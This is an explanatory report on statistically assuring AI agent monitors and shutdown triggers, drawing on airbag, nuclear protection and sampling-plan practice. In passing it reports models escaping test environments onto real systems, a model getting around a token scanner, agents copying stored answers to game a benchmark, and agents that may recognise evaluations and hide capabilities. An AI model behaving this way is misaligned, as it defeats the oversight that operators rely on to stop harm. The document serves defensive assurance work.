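# Assuring AI monitors and shutdown triggers that activate only in rare conditions

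## Why some safety mechanisms cannot be tested where they matter

A car's airbag lies folded in the steering wheel for years and has to inflate within a fraction of a second in a crash. Inflating an airbag uses it up, so nobody has tested the one in any particular car. Drivers trust it because of how the manufacturer built it and how other airbags performed in tests. Reliability engineers call such products one-shot devices. *Robust inference for non-destructive one-shot device testing under step-stress model* (2022) also lists fire extinguishers, missiles and disposable napkins as examples.

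Companies that run AI agents depend on safety mechanisms that are similarly hard to test. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example by running commands or sending files. Nearly everything an agent does is harmless, but a few of its actions could do serious damage. For those, the company keeps a monitor, which is a program that reads the agent's activity and flags what looks dangerous, and some means of stopping the agent. Assurance means justifying, with evidence, the belief that these mechanisms will act when they have to. The obvious evidence would be a test under the conditions they are meant for, but those conditions are an agent doing real harm. So it matters how far the methods used to assure airbags, relief valves and reactor shutdown systems also apply to AI agents.

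### From a dangerous action to a stopped agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to free some disk space on a server. The agent finds a password that opens the company's backup store, logs in and begins to delete the backups. Meanwhile, the company's software keeps a transcript of the run, which records the agent's instructions, any visible reasoning, its actions and their results. Whether the company still has backups an hour later depends on four things.

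The agent's activity first has to reach the monitor. Monitoring coverage is the share of activity that does, and it falls short of 100% wherever agents run on machines whose logs go elsewhere. The monitor, often itself an AI model, then has to flag the transcript. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous transcripts it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. Because some flags are false alarms, a rule or person has to decide whether a flag should lead to an order to stop the agent. This rule or person is the shutdown trigger. Finally, the order has to take effect before the last backup is gone. The shutdown path consists of every step from the flag to the agent having stopped, including the alert, decision, command, and execution.

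A demand is an occasion that calls for the mechanism to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the mechanism fails when one occurs. A failure anywhere in the chain counts. If a tired reviewer dismisses a correct flag, the backups are lost just as they would be if the monitor had missed the transcript.

Published figures rarely cover every step from monitoring an AI's output to reviewing and escalating what is flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic check their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of harmful actions that a misbehaving agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters, which can discard a flagged transcript before any person reads it. GovAI asks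 companies to publish the share of output that monitors cover, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that independent evaluators inside a company should examine coverage, how reliably monitors flag harmful actions, and how flags are escalated and reviewed.

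The time lag matters because GovAI describes offline monitoring, in which the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. In the backup case, an offline monitor could help the company learn what had happened and prevent a repetition, but the backups would already be gone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works unattended over long periods. This monitor follows the run as it unfolds and can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the run and lets it continue if the alarm was false. Because the pause comes before the human judgement, a slow reviewer delays the work but does not cause the company to lose data.

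A hypothetical company's agents produce 10 million transcripts a year, about ten of them dangerous, and its management will accept at most one dangerous episode in ten years that nobody stops. Over ten years the safety mechanism will face about 100 demands, so it may fail on at most 1 in 100. That limit applies to the whole chain of seeing, flagging, judging and stopping. If each step failed independently on 1 demand in 100, the chain would fail on almost 4 in 100.

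Some kinds of dangerous transcript may be rarer than one in a million. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had entered outside systems without authorisation, and had found four. This count covers only one kind of incident, and an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, so it does not show how often agents do dangerous things in general. The missed case also points to a further difficulty for the invented company, which cannot be sure how many demands it has had. A failed airbag leaves a wreck to investigate, but a dangerous transcript that nobody flags stays in the archive among 10 million others.

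### Four obstacles to a direct test

A direct test would place a working agent where it could do serious harm, let it try, and record whether the mechanism stopped it. Such a test is hard to run because the condition that activates the mechanism is too dangerous to create, occurs too rarely to wait for, and takes a form nobody knows in advance. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

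Car makers can safely create the dangerous condition they need to test by crashing a car with dummies into a barrier inside a test hall. Tests of AI agents rely on software to contain the damage, and in 2026 that containment failed several times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which its Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for the evaluation, gained access to real computer systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment. According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and that model also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the production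 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) requires such tests to stop if the activity could affect real systems or people outside the test, exceeds the agreed limits, or can no longer be monitored adequately. The rule is reasonable, but it ends the test at about the point where the condition of interest begins. It also depends on a working monitor and shutdown path, and the test was supposed to establish whether they work.

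Waiting for a natural occurrence is no better. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the arithmetic for airliners, whose critical systems must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If all engineers know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%. Supporting the airliner figure by testing alone would take about a billion hours, which is roughly 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel. The invented company's target is much less strict, at 1 failure in 100 demands, but it gets only about ten demands a year and will probably have replaced both the agent and the monitor several times before it reaches a hundred.

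Drawing transcripts at random does not help much either. If the company read 100,000 of them, it would have about a one in ten chance of finding even one dangerous transcript. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the same problem for drones and autonomous vessels, where ordinary testing can use most of its resources on uneventful cases and reveal very little about how likely failure is. Serious crashes are also rare for any one car, but this hardly hinders airbag testing because engineers can stage a crash whenever they like. With an agent capable of serious damage, staging the event would be irresponsible and waiting for it would be too dangerous.

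Testers also need to know which failures to test for. Car crashes vary in speed and angle, but engineers know the physics and can list the main types. Even so, it can be hard to tell after a crash whether the airbag's control unit made the right decision. *Challenges in Evaluating Airbag Control Unit Performance* (2005) warns that neither the damage to a car nor its speed necessarily correlates with whether the airbag should have deployed. This problem is mild for airbags but severe for AI monitors. According to *Hodoscope* (2026), most monitoring relies on human-written rules or on AI judges prompted to look for possible failure modes, and both depend on someone having thought of the failure. Some agents on a coding test, for example, copied the correct answer from the project's stored history of changes instead of working it out. The method in *Hodoscope*, which groups behaviour without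 labelled examples of misconduct, led to the discovery of a similar loophole that had inflated five models' scores on another benchmark.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) treats the reliability of AI monitors as an open question, partly because they may struggle with unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. After OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways its evaluations had not captured, the company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Even if a monitor catches every example in a test set, the result is evidence that it will catch the next dangerous action only to the extent that the action resembles those examples.

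The remaining obstacle is that a capable agent may detect that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour or hide what it can do. Airbags do not have this problem, because they inflate the same way in a laboratory as on a motorway. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends collecting evidence through a one-way channel, so that nothing the monitor finds gets back to the agent, but acknowledges that the agent may still recognise the monitoring. If the monitor detects nothing during a test, the agent may be harmless or may simply have recognised the test.

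A monitor is easier to test than an airbag in one respect, because using it does not destroy it. An airbag maker has to sacrifice units for every test, while a company can run a monitor over the same million transcripts as often as it likes. Reliability engineers classify such a mechanism as a non-destructive one-shot device, which they can test again if it has not failed. However, the company has hardly any genuine cases in which the monitor should activate to test it on.

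### Three substitutes and their assumptions

Engineers who cannot run the direct test fall back on quality assurance, sampling and proxy testing.

Quality assurance involves examining how people designed and built a mechanism, and treating good design and construction as grounds for expecting it to work properly. For systems such as flight controls and nuclear shutdown, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a sequence in which engineers identify the hazards, derive requirements from them, write a specification, and check that the finished system meets the specification and contains nothing beyond it that could do unacceptable harm. The engineers gather the reasons and evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. This approach assumes that somebody understands the mechanism almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for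 machine learning, where training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights and the inner workings stay opaque.

Testing a sample tells us about the rest of a group if the tested and untested members are alike in whatever determines success. Manufacturers rely on this assumption when they fire some airbag inflators from a batch in order to sell the others. *Bayesian Estimation of Reliability for Batches of High Reliability Single Use Parts* (Pintar, 2012) compares statistical methods for this procedure. Copies of an AI monitor are identical, so a company learns little by testing several of them. It has to sample the transcripts that the monitor judges instead, and assume that they are like the ones the monitor will judge in the future.

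Proxy testing tries the mechanism on a stand-in for the real condition. Engineers who cannot wait years for a part to age speed up the process by raising the temperature, pressure or humidity, and companies that cannot let an agent do harm test the monitor on synthetic attacks. This assumes that the stand-in resembles the real condition in the respects that matter to the mechanism. GovAI makes its recommendations conditional on this resemblance, because detection figures from synthetic attacks are informative only if real attacks would look similar. DNV sets a similar condition for simulators and reasonably adds that conditional evidence still counts, provided that the conditions are explicit and other people can challenge them.

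### Fixed triggers and learned monitors

How well each substitute works depends on the kind of mechanism it has to support. A fixed trigger acts on a condition that somebody has written down in full, such as a rule that blocks every connection to a listed network address. A learned monitor makes a judgement instead. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a monitor that estimates the probability that each transcript deserves a flag. For the experiment, the researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. In the invented company, the same false alarm rate would produce about 500,000 false flags a year, when only ten transcripts are dangerous.

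Most of the obstacles do not apply to the fixed trigger. Engineers can read the rule, compare it with the requirement and send a harmless request to the blocked address to see whether it gets through. That test is very nearly the same as the real event, so quality assurance can establish most of what engineers need to know. The rule may still fail to cover the danger. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner detected an authentication token, a string that grants access to a system, and blocked the model's first attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then found a way around the scanner. OpenAI's response included a monitor that checks the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved.

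Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to trust simple guards that engineers have built and checked by conventional means. They grant that this is often impossible, since a guard for a self-driving car needs machine learning just to perceive other vehicles, and they suggest layers in which simpler systems guard the guards that use AI. The backup case has the same difficulty. Deleting old backups may be sabotage or housekeeping, depending on what the company asked for and what else the agent did, so a list of forbidden commands would either miss the sabotage or block the housekeeping. A learned monitor can take this context into account, but conventional quality assurance covers much less of how it works. Engineers can establish that every log reaches the monitor and that the version in use is the one the company tested. To judge whether it will flag the next dangerous transcript, they must rely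 on sampling and proxy tests, which assume that the test cases resemble the real ones. The software that carries a stop order to the agent is conventional, so engineers can check and test it much as they would a fixed trigger.

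## Setting a failure target and counting the tests it needs

A company that relies on test cases first has to decide what the tests should show. "The monitor catches dangerous agents" will not do, because a monitor that caught one in fifty could arguably satisfy it. A testable claim names the dangerous behaviour, the workloads in which it may occur, the time within which the agent must have stopped, and the failure rate the company permits. For the agent that deletes backups, the claim might read as follows:

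> When an agent on the company's production servers starts deleting backups that its instructions do not cover, the mechanism stops it within 30 seconds. The mechanism fails to do this at most 1 time in 100, and it stops at most 1 harmless run in 1,000.

Each part of the claim prevents a dispute that might otherwise arise after the test. The behaviour determines which transcripts count as demands, and the mention of instructions excludes an agent that clears out old backups on request. The workload defines where the evidence applies. A contractor's laptop falls outside it, so the company needs another claim or safeguard for that laptop. The time limit has to be based on how quickly the agent can do damage. If an agent needs two minutes to empty the archive, a stop after three minutes is a failure even if the monitor flagged the agent immediately, and a 30-second limit allows the loss of about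 a quarter of the backups.

Engineers can express a permitted failure rate in several ways, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the choice far from trivial. Flight-control software works all the time, so a rate per hour or per flight makes sense. For a telephone switch, the share of time out of service may matter more. The probability of failure on demand suits a system that acts only when another system has become unsafe, as in their example of a reactor's emergency shutdown. A mechanism that stops AI agents also acts only in such cases, so this measure suits it too. The measure also counts failures that a monitor's test scores leave out. If the monitor is offline for 1% of the year and demands come at random times, the mechanism fails on 1 demand in 100 for that reason alone.

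### From ten demands a year to a target of 0.01

With ten demands a year, the invented company's limit of 1 failure in 100, or 0.01, gives an average of one unstopped episode in ten years, but management asked for at most one. If the failure probability is exactly 0.01, the company has a 37% chance of no unstopped episode over those 100 demands, a 37% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more. To be 95% sure of no more than one in ten years, it would need a mechanism that fails on at most about 1 demand in 280. The target also depends on the estimate of ten demands a year. With 30 dangerous transcripts a year, a mechanism that met the 0.01 target would still let one through about every three years. Using 0.01 keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real company should probably set a lower limit to leave some margin.

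IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For rarely used functions, level 1 covers probabilities of failure on demand between 0.1 and 0.01. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers 0.0001 to 0.00001. The company's target is on the border between levels 1 and 2, so it is modest by industrial standards.

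The fit is not exact, because IEC 61508 treats a function as seldom used only if it faces no more than one demand a year, and the company's mechanism faces ten. For busier functions the standard uses dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. One unstopped episode in ten years is one in about 88,000 hours, which is slightly too frequent for level 1. On either scale the level applies to the whole safety function, so a supplier who offers a "level 2 monitor" has told the company little about whether its agents will stop.

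Nuclear regulators also limit the reliability an operator may claim. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, generally allows no claim of a failure probability below about 0.3 for a computer-based system without a sufficiently robust justification. It gives 0.0001 as the lowest probability that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. The company's 0.01 is well within that limit, but without evidence to support it, the company would have to use the default of 0.3 and expect three unstopped episodes a year.

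### The false alarm budget

A monitor that flags every transcript never misses a dangerous one, so a limit on missed cases means little without a limit on false alarms. If 10 million transcripts a year include ten dangerous ones, a false alarm rate of just 0.1% produces about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the monitor catches all ten, only about 1 in 1,000 flagged transcripts will be dangerous.

It is probably easier to set this budget by starting with how many alarms the company can handle. Ten thousand a year is about 27 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. At the 5% false alarm rate used in METR's experiment, the company would need about fifty reviewers, and people who see almost nothing but false alarms might not recognise a real one.

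Some triggers stop the agent before anyone reviews the flag, so the budget has to cover interrupted work as well as reviewers' time. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, proposes monitors that check aircraft and cars against safety rules, and warns that false alarms are a danger as well as a nuisance. The same may be true for agents, since stopping one halfway through moving a database could leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent continue.

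The false alarm rate is easy to measure because the company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts in less than four days, nearly all of them harmless. At a rate of 0.1%, the monitor would flag about 100 of these, give or take 20 by chance, so within a week the company would know its false alarm rate to within about a fifth of its value. Any dangerous transcripts in the sample would be too few to change the result much. The company has no comparable supply of dangerous transcripts for measuring the probability of failure on demand.

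### How many demands without a failure

Suppose the mechanism fails on each demand with probability q, regardless of what happened on earlier demands. The probability that it handles n demands without a failure is then (1 − q)^n. If q = 0.01, this probability is 37% for 100 demands and slightly less than 5% for 299. A run of 100 successes is therefore weak evidence that q is below 0.01, but a tester who sees 299 successes in 299 tests can claim this with 95% confidence.

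Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give the general rule. To find the upper bound on q at a confidence of 1 − α, one solves (1 − q)^n = α. For small q the solution is close to ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, which gives the convenient bound of 3/n. At 99% the bound is about 4.6/n. The exact numbers, with the time the company would need if it waited for real demands, are these:

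| Failure probability to support | Failure-free demands at 95% confidence | Failure-free demands at 99% confidence | Years of real demands, at ten a year and 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3,000 |

The 95% means that a mechanism that fails on at least 1 in 100 demands will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the mechanism meets its target.

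Good mechanisms can also easily fail this test. One that fails on 1 demand in 200, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 demands without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a mechanism may fail on no more than about 1 demand in 2,800. The company can give good mechanisms a better chance by planning a longer test that allows a few failures. At most one failure in 473 demands, or two in 628, supports the 0.01 target at 95% confidence. The company has to set the test length and the number of failures allowed beforehand, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad mechanism extra chances to pass.

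For conventional software, IEC 61508 assumes a test with no failures. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that if a nuclear protection system does fail during the test, engineers have to correct the software and restart the count from zero. A learned monitor does not fit this procedure well. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that nobody can locate the source of an error in a neural network's code and that some errors will always remain, so test results for such systems only make sense statistically. After a miss, the company can retrain its monitor or rewrite the monitor's instructions, but the result is a different monitor. The transcripts that prompted the change are no longer a fair test, because the developers have fitted the new version to them.

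### Where testing alone runs out

Littlewood and Strigini would rather calculate the chance of future failures directly than state a confidence bound. By their calculation, an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time t0 without failing should give it a t0/(t0 + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. This gives Bloomfield and Rushby's even odds when t equals t0. For the invented company, one year without an unstopped episode would give a 1 in 10 chance of no such episode in the next nine years.

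Someone who already has good reasons for confidence in a program, such as how engineers built it, can conclude more than the test alone supports. But Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all the support for the stronger conclusion must then come from those earlier reasons. To claim a typical time to failure a thousand times longer than the test, a person essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins.

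Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th. Total testing time rose much faster, from 22 times the estimated mean to 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and removing them improves the program only slightly. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company that trains its monitor on each missed transcript can similarly expect to fix the common blind spots first and to take longer and longer to find the rest.

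In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) at NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, a single failure would take 114 years on average to appear. To see whether debugging could reach that target sooner, they extrapolated the improvement seen in six experimental programs. They found that removing the last necessary fault would take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program, even with slow programs and tests that ran a thousand times faster than real use.

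These results do not rule out the company's target, which is far less strict. If the company can stage demands, it needs 299 of them, and a monitor that takes a minute per transcript could process that many in five hours. Worse damage would call for a stricter target, which is harder to test. If management would accept one unstopped episode in a thousand years, the target at ten demands a year would be 0.0001, and the company would have to stage about 30,000 different and realistic dangerous episodes without a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at level 4, even though it also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

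### Five thousand simulated emergencies at Sizewell B

Engineers ran a test on this scale for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its computer-based primary protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shuts down the reactor when they leave the safe range. According to *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications*, the automatic safety system, which also includes a hard-wired secondary system, has prime responsibility for the first 30 minutes of a potentially dangerous event, and operators cannot override its shutdown actions during that time. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the primary system's required probability of failure on demand as 0.001.

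*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to test a representative set of the equipment with a harness developed by Rolls-Royce and Associates. The final version of the system then went through 5,000 simulated demands. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that these tests supported the claimed failure probability of 0.001 per demand at 99% confidence, the level that the regulator recommends. That claim requires 4,603 failure-free demands, about 400 fewer than the engineers ran.

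The number is meaningful only because a reactor protection system comes close to meeting the conditions that IEC 61508 sets for such tests. The standard requires at least 100 tests with no failures, a reliable way of noticing failures, independent tests, and test demands distributed like those in real use. Noticing a failure is easy at Sizewell B, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. An AI monitor's failures are similarly easy to notice if the testers put the dangerous action into the transcript themselves. With transcripts from real use, someone first has to decide which ones are dangerous, and reasonable people may disagree, for example about an agent that perhaps deleted too many backups.

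Even with results like these, the regulator, ONR, expects the case for the software to rest primarily on deterministic methods, with excellent production and independent checks of the finished system, though it highly recommends statistical testing as well. The technique has stayed in use in Britain. Engineers at the Dungeness B power station used it to support a claim that the more critical parts of a replacement computer system had a failure probability below 0.01. This is the same target that the invented company set. Slides from EDF Energy (2024) describe the technique as one way to build confidence in devices for nuclear plants, in which a program draws tests at random from a model of the device's expected use.

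### When 3,000 transcripts count as 144

The tests at Sizewell B were independent partly because the protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so its software always starts from the same state. This also let the engineers run simulated emergencies in quick succession. A monitor that processes each transcript separately and retains nothing from the previous one has the same advantage.

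IEC 61508 also requires test runs to be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and sets of test transcripts easily break this rule. Bishop and Povyakalo note that conventional software that fails on a sequence of inputs will always fail on that sequence again. Running one transcript 299 times therefore counts as a single test. A monitor based on a language model may give different answers to the same transcript, but repeating the transcript measures only that variation.

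Transcripts that merely resemble one another fall somewhere in between. Suppose the company designs 30 tasks in which an agent can do something dangerous and generates 100 dangerous transcripts from each. The monitor flags all 3,000. This would support a miss rate below 0.001 if the transcripts were independent, but the hundred from one task involve the same files, tools and kind of damage. If the monitor catches one, it will probably catch most of the others.

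Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview 100 people in each of 30 villages. They divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 100 transcripts per task and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 3,000 transcripts give about as much information as 144 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.001 to 3/144, or about 0.02, which is twice the company's limit for the whole mechanism.

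Generating more transcripts from the same 30 tasks would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.2, even a million of them would carry no more information than 30/0.2 = 150 independent transcripts. Writing more tasks helps much more. Ten transcripts from each of 84 tasks make only 840, but they carry as much information as 300 independent transcripts, which is just enough for a bound of 0.01.

The correlation is the weak point in this calculation, because the company cannot estimate it from a test with no misses. The company could borrow a figure from an earlier, weaker monitor, or check whether the current monitor's suspicion scores vary more between tasks than within them, but the current monitor's misses might cluster differently. The formula is also designed for estimating averages and gives only rough guidance when there are no failures. A cautious assessor could instead count each task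 as one test. Thirty tasks without a miss would then put an upper bound of just under 0.1 on the miss rate.

Real demands may arrive in clusters too. If fifty copies of an agent receive the same badly written instruction, several may start deleting backups on the same afternoon, and the monitor may miss all of them for the same reason. An average of one unstopped episode in ten years could then mean five episodes on one day and none in the rest of a fifty-year period. These would count the same against the failure target as five separate episodes, though the damage could be much harder to repair.

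### Weighting the tests by frequency in use

Reliability also depends on where a program runs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. In *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) conclude that tests of software that protects industrial plants must use inputs in about the same proportions as in operation. It is not enough that the plant could have produced each input.

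Wiesbrock illustrates the point with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs finds an accuracy of 94%. A second tester, who uses 100 pictures of cats and 900 of dogs, finds 86%. In Germany, where there are roughly four cats for every three dogs, the true figure would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could have found the true figure by weighting their cat and dog results by how common each animal is.

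The same correction works for a monitor that has missed some of its test cases. For example, a monitor might miss 2% of agents that delete backups and 10% of agents that switch off logging. If nine out of ten dangerous transcripts are deletions and the rest involve logging, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028. A test set with equal numbers of both would have given 0.06.

When the monitor has missed nothing in testing, every class has a miss rate of zero, so weighting the results changes nothing. For this case, Bishop and Povyakalo calculate a worst-case bound. For each class of demand, they divide its share of the demands in use by the number of failure-free tests it received. They then multiply the largest of these ratios by ln(1/α), which is about 3 at 95% confidence. If the mix of tests matches use exactly, all the ratios are equal and the bound is 3/n again. Otherwise,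 the class with the fewest tests relative to its share determines the bound.

In one worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five classes of demand. The rarest class gets only six of those tests because the engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If they are right, the tests support an upper bound of about 0.001 on the probability of failure. If the class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 0.04 with the same tests. Another 300 tests of the rare class would lower it to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, would keep the bound at 0.001 as long as no class exceeds its expected share by more than ten percentage points.

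For the invented company, the remedy can take few extra tests. Suppose it runs 300 tests and includes only three agents that switch off logging, because it expects these to make up 1% of demands. If they really make up 10%, the formula gives a bound of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and 27 more tests of that kind are enough to restore the 0.01 bound. If the company doesn't know how common any class is, it can run about 300 tests of each, and the bound then holds for any mixture of those classes. Twenty classes would need about 6,000 tests.

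Nuclear engineers know more about these shares than AI companies do. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* suggests that, for some nuclear safety systems, engineers can assume they understand the number and nature of the demands well. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes work in which Brookhaven National Laboratory took the possible emergencies from a test reactor's existing risk model and simulated them to produce realistic inputs for the reactor's safety system. A company with AI agents has no comparable model and perhaps a handful of past incidents. It could follow Wiesbrock, who lists the conditions in which an automatic train may have to detect an obstacle, estimates how often each occurs and how they depend on one another, and draws test cases from the result. For dangerous agents, many of those estimates would be guesses, but engineers can recalculate the bound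 as the estimates improve.

Weighting cannot correct two remaining kinds of error. An agent that tries to avoid detection, or a person who misuses the agent, may choose exactly the actions that the monitor misses, whereas pumps and pipes do not fail in a particular way because the protection system is bad at noticing it. Running 300 tests in every class protects the company against a shift from one class to another, but not against a shift towards the hardest cases within a class.

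The other error is to leave out a class. If 1 in 100 dangerous transcripts belongs to a class nobody has thought of, and the monitor misses all of them, those misses alone use up the company's allowance of 0.01, and no number of tests on the other classes will reveal them. The company could reserve part of the allowance for unknown classes, for example by requiring a failure probability of at most 0.005 on the known ones. That raises the number of failure-free demands needed from 299 to 598. The company would still have to judge whether the remaining 0.005 is enough for the unknown classes, and these tests cannot support that judgement.

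## Quality assurance and batch sampling

Makers of airbags and other one-shot devices cannot rely on testing alone. They fire a few units from each batch and otherwise depend on careful design and manufacturing. A company with an AI monitor can borrow both practices but has to adapt them.

### Firing a few units to accept the rest

In the simplest sampling plan, the manufacturer fires n units from a batch and ships the rest if at most c of the n fail. If a share p of a large batch is defective, the probability of exactly d failures in the sample is n!/(d!(n − d)!) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d). Summing this expression over d from 0 to c gives the probability that the batch passes. A graph of that probability against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve.

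NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute, works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3. The table sets its results beside a stricter plan that uses the same sample size but allows no failures:

| Share of the batch that is defective | Chance of passing, up to 3 failures allowed | Chance of passing, no failures allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.8% | 59% |
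| 3% | 93% | 21% |
| 5% | 74% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.4% |

Suppose the manufacturer and its customer agree that a batch with 2% defective units is tolerable and one with 10% is not. The plan that allows three failures has a 2% chance of rejecting the tolerable batch, which is the producer's risk, and a 22% chance of accepting the intolerable one, which is the consumer's risk. Firing 76 units instead of 52 reduces the consumer's risk to just under 5% but raises the producer's risk to about 7%.

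Makers of ordinary goods can also inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. NIST calculates that, under the 52-unit plan, this keeps the average share of defective items leaving the factory below 4%, however bad the original batches are. Makers of airbag inflators can't do this, because inspecting a whole batch would mean firing every inflator in it.

### Takata's records and its ageing inflators

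Takata, a Japanese company that supplied more than a fifth of the world's airbag systems in 2015, regularly tested a sample of inflators from each production line, which is called lot acceptance testing. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, the company admitted that it had given car makers falsified test results, including lot acceptance data, from about 2000 to 2015. Takata had known since about 2000 that some inflators ruptured in tests. Three executives called removing or altering unfavourable results "XX-ing" the data. One of them wrote in 2005 that they had no choice but to manipulate the results and needed to "cross the bridge together".

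A sampling plan assumes that the reported number of failures is accurate. If someone deletes the failures before reporting the results, every batch passes, no matter how many units the company tests. Takata set up a compliance committee and a whistleblower hotline in about 2006, but neither exposed the fraud. According to the Department of Justice, senior executives knew of at least some of the falsification by 2009, and Takata disciplined nobody involved until 2015.

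Many of the inflators became dangerous only after years in a car, so honest records would not have been enough. Their propellant, a form of ammonium nitrate, slowly degrades when exposed to moisture and repeated temperature changes. It then burns too fast and can burst the metal housing. Orbital ATK's *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* found that several conditions had to coincide, including the lack of a drying agent and long exposure to repeated heat in the presence of moisture. A new inflator fired at the factory has not had that exposure. Takata (2016) described the moisture as seeping in over about a decade, while Fleet Management Weekly reported that degradation could occur as early as six years after manufacture.

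NHTSA, the US road safety agency, counts about 67 million recalled Takata airbags, 28 confirmed deaths in the United States and at least 400 alleged injuries. The risk rose so much with age that some car makers temporarily replaced old inflators with new ones of the same defective design.

Even a sample of aged inflators could easily have missed the fault. Harold Blomquist, an expert who advised the agency, said the rupture rate was generally under 1% for many of the defective types, and that this made it hard to design a laboratory programme that would detect ruptures. If 1 inflator in 200 would rupture, there is a 77% chance that none in a sample of 52 would. For a later series of Takata inflators, Northrop Grumman (2022) collected units from the field and modelled how many years it would take for an inflator in Miami's climate to reach a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Repeated sampling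 of this kind can reveal a fault that develops after the factory test.

### Sampling demands instead of copies

Firing 52 inflators is informative because the inflators differ slightly, for example in the quality of a seal, while the demand is much the same each time. Copies of an AI monitor are identical but the demands on them vary, so the company has to sample demands instead.

The invented company can still use the operating characteristic curve if it treats the dangerous transcripts the monitor will face as the batch, and each transcript the monitor would miss as a defective unit. The table then shows that the plan with n = 52 and c = 3 is far too lenient, because a monitor with a miss rate of 5% would pass about three times in four, although the limit for the whole mechanism is 1%. The zero-failure bound, which requires 299 tests without a failure, suits that limit better.

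Drawing the sample is harder than doing the calculation. An inspector can give every inflator in a batch the same chance of selection because the whole batch is in the warehouse. A company testing a monitor cannot sample next year's dangerous transcripts, which do not exist yet, so it has to use past incidents, of which it has few, and examples it writes itself.

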